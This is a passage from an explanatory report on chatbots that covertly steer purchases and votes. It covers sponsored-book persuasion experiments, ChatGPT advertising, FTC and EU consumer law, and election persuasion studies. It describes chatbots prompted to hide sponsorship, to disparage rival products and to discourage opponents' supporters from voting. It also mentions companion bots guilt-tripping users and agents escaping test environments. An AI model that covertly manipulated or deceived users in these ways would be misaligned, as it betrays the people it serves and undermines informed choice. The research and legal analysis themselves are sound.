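The models differed widely in the flight test but not in the book experiment, which may be due to the prompts. The instruction was mild in the flight test and forceful in the book experiment, where the prompts for the two conditions that hid the sponsorship also stated that participants had consented to deception. The book experiment therefore measures what these models can do when they comply, but is weaker evidence of how readily they would comply with a real shop's instructions.

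Salvi and colleagues tested only one cheap product, books, in a single short session, and nobody spent their own money. They asked participants not to look the books up online. Someone buying a laptop or a pension would probably check elsewhere, which should weaken the effect. Repeated use could strengthen or weaken the effect, depending on whether people come to trust the chatbot or grow suspicious of it. Choosing the sponsored books at random probably made persuasion harder, because the model often had to promote a book that was not the best match for the participant, whereas a real advertiser would choose its audience.

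A smaller weakness is that the researchers ran the search, placement and open persuasion conditions in January and the other two in February, so the figure of 183 compares two groups recruited a few weeks apart. Both groups came from the same pool by the same method, and a gap of 18 points is too large for the difference in timing to explain. This doesn't mean the gap would be the same for votes, where covert steering has had far less effect.

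### Advertising in chatbots people use

OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT on 16 January 2026, three days before the first book experiment began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a last resort. Fortune (2026) reported that the ads would appear at the bottom of answers for US users on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI began testing the ads on 9 February and promised that they would not influence the answers. According to its help page, the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers cannot shape or rank ChatGPT's answers.

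The conversation determines which ads a user sees, even though ads are not supposed to influence what the chatbot says. According to Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, advertisers write short descriptions of the moments when a buyer might want their product. Osmundson (2026) describes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* how a language model then interprets what the user wants over several messages, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ad.

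Accounts differ on what else the system uses to choose ads. In February, The Decoder reported that earlier chats could affect which ad a user saw. By the end of August, Pogorelec (2026) had reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that ChatGPT chose ads based on the current conversation, not past chats or memories. In October, 404 Media bought ads and found that advertisers could also upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers to reach particular people. OpenAI replied, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target them, and that advertisers cannot see who matched.

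OpenAI at first allowed no ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by 12 August the company was accepting some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. That month, SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found ads on 28.7% of healthcare prompts, compared with 2.6% in Google's AI Mode. OpenAI's promise about answers is also company policy, as the health rule was, so its past restraint is limited evidence of what it will do next year.

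Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared official policies as of May. Google places ads above and below the AI summaries at the top of its search results (AI Overviews), and in some countries inside them. Microsoft delivers ads in Copilot Search and Copilot Answers. Perplexity lets people find and buy products without leaving the chat. In February, Search Engine Journal reported that Google was keeping ads out of its Gemini app and that Anthropic was advertising its refusal to run any in Claude. Retailers such as Amazon and Walmart have their own shopping assistants, Rufus and Sparky.

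Companies that sell ads beside a chatbot's answer have a financial reason to move those ads into the answer itself. Shops earned $0.89 per visit from ChatGPT ads, compared with $2.45 per visit from Google search ads (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). In the book experiment, putting the sponsored book first had hardly any effect, but having the chatbot argue for it more than doubled its share. These findings don't show that any company plans to move its ads into answers.

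### Who sees the ads, and whether anyone pays for the answer

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), published in October 2026 by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, analyses who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. In August, the same three researchers and Ro Encarnación had released a large audit, for which they created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that poorer accounts were more likely to get ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98, which compounds to odds about 45% lower over a difference of $30,000. The audit found no significant difference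 by race, but the sample was too small to settle that question. It also could not establish why income mattered. Advertisers' choices could produce the same pattern even if OpenAI is not targeting poorer people.

The auditors also found that the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's replies. SE Ranking's data also suggest this separation, since the advertiser was not among the answer's cited sources in 96.4% of placements. Both findings are consistent with OpenAI's account of its system.

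None of these audits tested whether payment changes the content of a deployed chatbot's answers. An answer can favour an advertiser without citing its website, for example by describing competitors with slightly less enthusiasm. Checking for this would require comparing answers to the same questions with and without the payment, but outsiders do not know when a payment starts. There is strong evidence that a chatbot can covertly redirect purchases, but no evidence yet that a company is selling this service to advertisers.

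## When does hidden steering of purchases break consumer law?

A company that sold hidden recommendations would come under consumer laws written long before chatbots existed. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. The European Union's main law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state has turned into national law. Authorities can enforce either law without waiting for a complaint, which helps when customers don't know they were steered. But both laws depend on what a typical shopper would have believed or chosen, which is hard to determine for some kinds of steering.

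### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions.

A general assistant that recommends one astronomy book because the publisher paid can mislead shoppers even if everything it says about the book is true. Someone who asks which book is best for a beginner will assume that the assistant chose it for that reason, and will be misled if the payment isn't disclosed. The assumption is reasonable because nothing on the screen points to a sponsor. The payment is material if shoppers who knew about it would be likely to discount the advice or look harder at the other titles. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or produce a customer who feels cheated,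 and it is enough that the recommendation misleads a significant minority of reasonable people.

The commission has already used this reasoning against rankings made by people. In 2020 it settled with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. According to the FTC's complaint, LendEDU told readers that its rankings were objective while selling higher places to the companies it ranked. A chatbot developer that advertised impartial answers while selling places in them would be in much the same position. A bookshop's own chatbot would be safer, since most customers expect a shop to promote its own stock.

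Unfairness is a separate test that doesn't require a misleading impression. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or to competition. Hidden steering meets the avoidance condition almost by definition, because people cannot avoid something they don't know about. A company might argue that sponsorship pays for a free assistant, though labelled advertising could pay for it too.

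Injury is harder to show, although the FTC can treat a small loss to many people as substantial. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, concealed persuasion produced about 183 extra sponsored choices per 1,000 shoppers. At that rate, ten million shoppers would make about 1.83 million extra sponsored choices. If each sponsored book cost $2 more than the one the shopper would otherwise have chosen, the total loss would be $3.66 million. If the sponsored book costs the same and suits the reader equally well, there is no loss and the unfairness case is very weak.

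### The FTC on chatbots

In May 2023 FTC staff published guidance for businesses on chatbots that influence what people believe and do. They warned that people may trust a chatbot's answers because it seems neutral, or because its personal pronouns and emojis make it seem to be on their side. Their main concern was companies that steer people, "deliberately or not", into harmful decisions about money, health, education, housing and jobs. They wrote that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it causes people to act against their own goals. They also said that AI output should clearly separate paid from unpaid material, and that people should know if they are being steered to a product because of a commercial relationship. An unlabelled paid recommendation would go against this advice, though staff guidance doesn't bind a court.

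Three years later, on 1 July 2026, the commissioners themselves proposed a policy statement with a different target, the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the theory is that AI companies lead people to expect accurate and objective answers, partly through their marketing and partly by offering the product as a tool for solving problems. A company that intentionally designs its system to pursue some other objective, without disclosing it, may therefore be deceiving its users. Errors that come from the limits of the technology generally raise less concern. A disclosure could solve the problem, but only if it were prominent enough to change what people expect, so a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough.

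Unlike the 2023 staff guidance, this theory does not cover unintended steering. It would not apply, for example, to a model that favours one publisher because its training data happened to praise that publisher.

The FTC (2026) announcement is mostly about ideology. It follows an order from President Trump and uses Colorado's AI law as its example of a state pushing companies to change what their models produce. The commissioners, who voted 2–0 to publish the proposal, argue that federal law overrides such state laws where the two conflict. Yet the theory fits a paid book recommendation better than a political answer. An official can find a publisher's payment in the company's accounts, but to judge whether a political answer is less than accurate, the official must first decide what the accurate answer is.

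Critics focused on the political use. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, wrote that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal and go back to protecting consumers. In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objected that the proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that it ignores Supreme Court rulings on free speech, which protect political answers more strongly than advertising. The lack of a deceived consumer would matter less in court, since the deception test doesn't require one. But the objection does expose a weakness, because the whole theory depends on what users expect from a chatbot, and the FTC would need evidence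 of that.

The comment period closed on 31 July, and the commission does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported on 30 September 2026 that the commission had confirmed an investigation, begun that summer, into the risks these companies' technology poses to consumers. The investigation came amid concern about safety, including incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. As reported, it does not indicate that the FTC is looking into steered purchases.

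### What the EU directive already bans

An authority applying the EU directive would start with its blacklist of practices that are banned as unfair in all circumstances, whether or not they change anyone's choice. One entry bans using editorial content in the media to promote a product for payment without making the payment clear. Another, added in 2019, bans search results that do not clearly disclose paid advertising or payment for a higher ranking. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology the trader uses to present them. That definition was not written for chatbots, but it fits well when a chatbot answers a request with a list of five books, and less well when it mentions a single book in the middle of a paragraph.

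For any practice not on the list, the authority must consider the effect on customers. An omission is misleading if it leaves out or hides information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, or if the trader does not reveal a commercial purpose that is not clear from the context. The omission must also be likely to cause the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. Such decisions include whether to buy, on what terms, and whether to keep the product. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that the decision to enter a shop also counts, so tapping through to a book's sales page probably does too.

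The average consumer in this test is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. This is a legal standard rather than a statistical average, and judges may rely on their own sense of how such a person would react. In the book experiment, most shoppers chose an unsponsored book even under concealed persuasion, so a judge could conclude that the persuasion would not have swayed the average consumer. The American rule about a significant minority avoids this problem.

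The directive also bans aggressive practices, including undue influence. A trader exerts undue influence by exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. This describes some of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested, whose chatbots tried to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. The definition best suits influence that people notice and resent. It fits poorly when a chatbot calls a rival book heavy going, because the reader feels no pressure.

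A general clause backs up these rules. It prohibits conduct that falls short of professional diligence (the care and honesty one may expect from a trader) and materially distorts how the average consumer behaves. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, calls the directive a "safety net" for all sectors in its statement *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. Courts and authorities can order a trader to stop without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence, so they can act even when the customers are content and the company says the model did it by itself.

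The directive applies less clearly to a general assistant than to a shop. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that competitors could not use the directive against a newspaper publisher that had failed to mark paid articles as advertisements, because the articles promoted other companies' products and not the newspaper. An assistant's provider that takes money from a publisher could try a similar argument, though the later ban on undisclosed paid search results is aimed at this sort of intermediary. The directive is even less certain to cover unpaid steering, because it applies only to "commercial practices" connected with promoting or selling a product. The DSA Observatory (2026), which studies EU platform law, has proposed widening that term to include all the influences, designs and interactions people meet online. Its proposal would also make exploiting "digital vulnerability" an explicit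 breach of professional diligence.

The United Kingdom kept the directive's structure after leaving the EU. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025, prohibits misleading omissions, aggressive practices and undisclosed paid editorial content. The larger change is that the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide for itself that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Previously, it had to go to court.

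### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would apply directly in all 27 member states. According to its explanatory memorandum, the proposal would keep the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and the blacklist, and add a chapter on digital practices.

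This change of form also affects enforcement. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) notes that the Commission currently coordinates national authorities but cannot enforce these rules itself. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission can enforce only provisions that apply directly, so the rules must be in a regulation for it to enforce them. A companion proposal would let it investigate large cross-border cases and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. If it chose to look for hidden steering, one authority with access to a company's records would be better placed to find it than 27 authorities waiting for complaints.

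Article 10 is the most promising provision for chatbots. It would prohibit any trader from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, contains similar wording, but it applies only to platforms and leaves out practices that consumer law covers. Article 10 also would not require pressure, whereas undue influence does and so fits quiet persuasion badly.

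Whether a chatbot's replies are part of its "interface" is debatable. A company could say the word means buttons, menus and layout. An authority could answer that in a chatbot the replies are the interface, and that an operator who writes a system prompt is organising them. The second reading seems better, since a chat window contains little besides the replies, but Parliament and the Council could settle the matter with a few words in the final text.

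Article 10 also comes with a blacklist of ten manipulative designs. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists fake notifications, complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A companion chatbot that keeps pleading after a user has said goodbye might fall under the last. A chatbot that describes one book warmly and four others flatly resembles none of the listed designs.

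The proposal would make it easier to treat time spent in an app as a consumer matter. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 3(3) counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, which confirms how authorities had come to interpret the directive. Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, including certain AI interactions. Its main remedy is an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, criticises this for leaving people to protect themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly out of concern for business models.

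Commentators also disagree about the new test for vulnerable consumers. Article 5(3) would cover people affected by disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. People tell chatbots about these troubles, but it is doubtful whether ordinary loneliness would be grave enough to meet the test. According to the blog's analysis, the Commission's preferred option had included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising omits it.

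### Agents that buy

The proposal's most specific rules on AI are in Article 26, which applies to software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that Article 26's definition of this software does not depend on the definition in the EU's AI Act, and that software is covered even when the user approves every purchase. On first use, people would choose whether to confirm every contract, none, or only those that meet criteria they set, such as a maximum price.

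The rule on payments overrides that choice. Lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry highlight this rule, Article 26(4)(b), in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). If the company behind the agent earns money by suggesting a purchase, or has another conflicting interest, the agent must disclose this and wait for the customer's approval. The lawyers compare this to a human agent's duty of loyalty. An agent funded by subscriptions could buy the astronomy book without asking, while one funded by commissions would have to get the customer's approval first.

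*Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert reactions to the proposal, includes shopping agents among the subjects that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act leave unregulated. Christoph Busch, the law professor who makes this point, also wrote work on AI agents that the Commission's impact assessment cites. The proposal would leave a gap for chatbots that can recommend a book but cannot buy it. If two assistants gave the same paid recommendation in the same words, Article 26 would cover only the one with a way to complete the purchase. The other would come under Article 10 and the rules carried over from the directive. Article 26 excludes financial services altogether, although consumers have far more money at stake when choosing a pension than when choosing a book.

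Article 26 also depends on customers reading a disclosure and reacting to it. The book experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will, because a "Sponsored" label beside the book did little to weaken the persuasion. A request to confirm may work better, since it appears at the moment of buying and is harder to overlook than a label, but the experiment didn't test one.

None of this is law yet. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Under the timetable in Busch and colleagues' introduction, the whole act would bind companies by 2030 at the latest.

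### Five set-ups under the existing laws

Suppose an independent shopping assistant took money from publishers and ran the five set-ups from the book experiment on real customers in the US and the EU. There seems to be no decided case on the chat versions, so the verdicts below come from applying the current legal tests.

| Set-up | US, section 5 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Paid search placement without a label | Probably deceptive | Banned outright |
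| Paid chat placement without a label | Probably deceptive | Probably banned outright |
| Undisclosed persuasion | Deceptive | Misleading omission, and probably banned outright |
| Labelled persuasion | Unclear | Unclear |
| Concealed persuasion | Deceptive | Misleading omission, and probably banned outright |

The search page is the easiest case in Europe because the blacklist describes it almost word for word. It was also the set-up with the least effect, as people using it chose a sponsored book about as often as chance would predict. EU law doesn't require evidence of an effect here, but in the US the company could argue that a placement with no measurable effect was not material. The FTC would have a good answer. It has told search engines since 2002 to mark paid results clearly, and its test is whether the information is likely to matter to shoppers, which one experiment would not settle.

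Paid placement in a chat is nearly the same case. The only new questions are whether a chatbot's reply counts as a search result in the EU and whether shoppers expect a chatbot to be impartial. The 2023 staff guidance supports the view that shoppers do expect this.

When the assistant argues for the sponsored book and hides the payment, authorities on both sides of the Atlantic have a strong case. Shoppers steered this way chose a sponsored title more than twice as often as when the chatbot only placed it first. Telling the model to avoid suspicion as well adds little to the legal analysis, because neither law requires intent. A system prompt ordering concealment would still be damaging evidence and could increase a fine, but concealment makes it less likely that anyone will ask to see the prompt.

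A defence lawyer could cite the finding that the label and the warning had no clear effect on what people chose. The lawyer might argue that if telling people about the sponsorship hardly changes what they buy, leaving it out was not material under US law and did not cause a different decision under EU law, so neither law required a label.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The experiment did not rule out a sizeable effect, which would be material. If shoppers overlook or misunderstand a label, their choices don't show what they would do if they understood it. Some people who had kept their book under concealed persuasion gave it up once the researchers explained everything, so the facts mattered to them. Still, the argument shows why a blacklist is useful, because an authority that can rely on an outright ban doesn't have to argue about what shoppers would have done.

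### When the label is there

Labelled persuasion is hard to classify because the label satisfies the rules that make the other set-ups easy to classify. The shopper can see that the book is being advertised, and companies are allowed to praise what they advertise.

The label appeared only beside the sponsored book, but the assistant also played down the other four. A shopper may take a warning about a rival book as honest advice, without realizing that the assistant gave it to help the sponsor. An FTC lawyer could call this a half-truth, because the shopper knows about the payment but not how far it shaped the conversation. The company would reply that it warned shoppers at the start that the assistant would promote some books, and that the assistant's remarks about the rivals were true or at least defensible.

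The legal answer would depend largely on whether disclosure means telling people something or making sure they understand it. The FTC's 2026 proposal sets the stricter standard, since a disclosure has to be prominent enough to change what users expect. The experiment didn't measure how well shoppers understood the label. Asking them whether they thought the descriptions of the unsponsored books were impartial would help show whether they did.

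Unfairness looks like a poor substitute, because the company would say that a shopper who sees a label can avoid the injury by ignoring the book. In the EU, a claim of undue influence fails because the assistant puts no pressure on the shopper, which leaves the general clause. An authority would have to show that disparaging four books to sell a fifth breaches professional diligence, even though many human booksellers have done it. The stronger argument is that people come to an assistant for advice, so it should meet the standard of an adviser. Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would give the authority a more direct route, because a practice can manipulate people even when they know they are seeing advertising. The proposal would still need a working definition of "manipulate", and philosophers do not agree on one.

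### When the buyer is content

A deception case can succeed even if the buyer enjoys the book. The FTC treats a material deception as likely to injure consumers because they might have chosen differently without it. An EU authority can also order a company to stop the practice without showing that anyone lost money. US and EU law both protect people's choices as well as their money, which is close to Susser and colleagues' view that hidden influence wrongs people even when it does them no harm.

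Whether the buyer is satisfied matters a great deal to an unfairness case. The 2023 guidance is also harder to apply to a satisfied buyer, because it describes manipulation as leading people to act against their own goals. Someone who wanted a good novel and got one has not acted against any goal, except perhaps the goal of choosing for themselves. An overpriced ticket, like the sponsored one in the flight test by Wu, Liu and colleagues, would be a much clearer injury.

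Compensation depends even more on the customer. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, but they can sue under state consumer laws, many of which require proof of a loss. Since a 2019 reform, EU law has given consumers harmed by unfair practices a right to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction. Someone who is happy with the book and doesn't know why the assistant recommended it will not use any of these laws.

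The publishers of the other four books have a better reason to complain, and the EU directive allows member states to let competitors sue. But each publisher sees only slightly lower sales than it expected that month, and has no evidence connecting them to a chatbot.

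## Can a conversation with a chatbot change a vote?

Ballots are secret, so researchers who want to know whether chatbots change votes have to ask people how they intend to vote, and then judge how well the answers predict their votes.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot could change voters' preferences in three national elections. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They also said how likely they were to vote and whom they would choose if the election were that day. Half then picked the policy issue that mattered most to them in a candidate, and the other half picked the personal quality. Everyone wrote a few sentences about their choice. A chatbot received these answers and argued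 for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, over three rounds of messages. The team instructed it to be subtle, positive, respectful and fact-based. In 2025 the team ran similar experiments about Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and about Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki in Poland.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (points out of 100) | Gap in stated vote (percentage points) |
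|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

Each gap is the difference between people whose chatbot argued for one candidate and people whose chatbot argued for the other. The Canadian and Polish gaps are for the standard prompt, which only some of the participants' chatbots used. No group discussed a non-political topic, so the effect of one chatbot compared with no political conversation is probably about half the gap. The averages also include people who already agreed with their chatbot and had little room to move. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris in about six minutes.

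The two kinds of gap are easy to confuse. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more in many cases. A 10-point shift could mean that one opponent in ten changed sides, but it could equally mean that every opponent moved from 90 to 80 on the preference scale and nobody changed their vote. The stated-vote figures show that some people in these experiments did change their stated vote.

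The American chatbots also encouraged their own candidate's supporters to vote and tried to discourage the opponent's supporters from voting, for example by pointing out that a single vote would not decide the election. Among the candidate's own supporters, the stated chance of voting rose by about 2.5 points out of 100. The attempts to discourage the other side had no detectable effect.

More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the change in preference remained, or a quarter if everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original view. They based this on whether the people who moved most during the conversation were still furthest from where they had started. Some of the effect probably lasted, but the estimate of a third is uncertain because a direct comparison of the two randomly assigned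 groups gives weaker evidence. The gap in preference between the groups had shrunk to about a quarter of its original size, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample like this. The gap in stated votes was still 3.0 percentage points for Harris but had disappeared for Trump.

### Facts, and how true they were

In Canada and Poland, some chatbots had an instruction not to use facts or evidence. With that instruction, the gap in preference fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. This fits the earlier finding that prompting chatbots to use facts and evidence persuades best, but the instruction also banned reasoning and counterarguments, so the missing facts may not explain the whole drop. Telling the Polish chatbots not to tailor their arguments to the voter made no clear difference.

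Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were both rarer and less persuasive. As with the sales tactics in the book experiment, the link with persuasion is only a correlation.

Another AI model with web access rated the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100. Most scored well, but statements supporting Trump scored 22.5 points lower on average than those supporting Harris. The right-leaning candidate's chatbot also scored lower in Canada and Poland, by about 5 and 6 points. The American pattern appeared again when Lin and colleagues gave 12 other models the same task. They also asked 801 Democrats and Republicans to check 80 of the ratings, and on average the group agreed with every one.

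The ratings reflect bias and omissions as well as false statements. The model gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's openness, partly because it was "subjective and heavily biased", and marked down a passage on Trump's education policy partly for leaving out criticism. Passages on both sides lost points this way, so these deductions are unlikely to explain the whole difference in ratings between the candidates.

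### Why the American presidential race moved less

By the autumn of 2024, most Americans had held an opinion of Trump for years. A referee wrote in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics and that Trump in particular inspires strong opinions. Lin and colleagues' data fit this explanation. Together, participants' initial preferences and the conversation they were given accounted for 94% of the variation in their final preferences in the US and 80% in Canada.

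An experiment in Massachusetts gives better evidence because it tested American voters on a much less familiar question, a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without a strong view, those whose chatbot argued for a yes vote ended 22.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than those whose chatbot argued for a no vote. Among strong opponents, those who talked to the yes chatbot ended 14.8 points higher than a control group whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs.

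The experiments also differed in other ways. Half of the American conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities, while the Canadian and Polish conversations were all about policy. In the American experiment, the gap was about 2 points for personal qualities and 3.8 for policy. The researchers also used different models in 2025, and only the American chatbots were also told to discourage opponents from voting. Even so, 3.8 is far below 10, so familiarity with the candidates probably explains much of the difference. This suggests that Ana Ruiz and Paul Dean, the imaginary candidates for mayor, would be easier to help or harm than a president.

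### Debaters, canvassers and campaign ads

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared AI with people who are good at changing minds. In the June 2026 study that included the champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions before and after a conversation, as in their 2025 experiments. This time, some participants talked by text with a person instead of an AI. The topics were ten British policy proposals, and a control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The figures below are points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

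| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, before coaching | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the proposals themselves, had three weeks' notice and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In the first two experiments, no human persuader was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI was on average. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

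The canvassers might have done better on a doorstep, since they don't usually work by typing to strangers. The AI would also look less persuasive in a presidential race than it did on these proposals, because the debaters had picked positions they thought they could argue well. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

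Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. Their main measure was the share of people who supported a position, so the results are in percentage points rather than points on a scale. In August 2025, four chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state college fees by 20.3 points on average, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised opposition to an increase by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because the video failed to play, so the researchers took its effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted for differences between the participants.

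A second experiment that November found effects of 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. A prompt asking for information increased Claude's effect but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 points to 11.0, so the advantage of facts seems to depend on the model. A model refused to argue its assigned side only once.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that two older versions of Claude were only about as persuasive as a human on video. Those conversations typically contained fewer than 300 words from the chatbot, compared with more than 600 in the later experiments. Longer replies may therefore explain part of the newer models' lead. Reading 600 words also takes a voter longer than watching a half-minute advertisement.

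### From a stated intention to a ballot

Voting takes more effort than saying "I would vote for Carney today." It often happens weeks after the conversation, so the person has time to reconsider and hears many other messages from campaigns, friends and the news. One of the journal's referees doubted that a shift of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale would have much influence on a national election. Another asked how many people had crossed the scale's midpoint.

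Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this can't easily explain effects that last for months, but asking people to do something that costs them money is a better check. In their final experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, participants who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 21.3 pence more, and those who talked to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

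The arguments that change people's political opinions can differ from those that get them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. For example, the version prompted to give information was among the best at changing opinions but came last for signatures. With only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship between changing opinions and getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing increased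 mainly among people who did.

A chatbot could therefore get one side's supporters to the polls even when a survey shows little change in opinion. But signing a petition is much easier than voting, because participants could do it within minutes, while the conversation was fresh. None of these experiments measured whether anyone voted, or for whom.

### A race decided by 5,000 votes

Suppose a million people are going to vote for mayor, and Dean would beat Ruiz by 5,000 votes, or half a percentage point. If a chatbot argues for Ruiz in conversations with voters, how many does it have to reach for Ruiz to win?

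The American experiment gives a low estimate of how much a conversation with a chatbot can shift votes. People who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.06 percentage points more likely to choose Harris and 2.22 points less likely to choose Trump than people who talked to the pro-Trump one. The margin between the candidates therefore differed by 5.28 points between the two groups. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved the margin by half that, 2.64 points, or about 26 votes per 1,000 conversations. The same calculation for Canada gives 9.12 points, or about 91 votes.

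The table shows how far the margin would move toward Ruiz if people voted as they said they would. "Faded" means a third of the effect remains on election day.

| Voters reached | US effect | US effect, faded | Canadian effect | Canadian effect, faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 264 | 88 | 912 | 304 |
| 100,000 (10%) | 2,640 | 880 | 9,120 | 3,040 |
| 500,000 (50%) | 13,200 | 4,400 | 45,600 | 15,200 |

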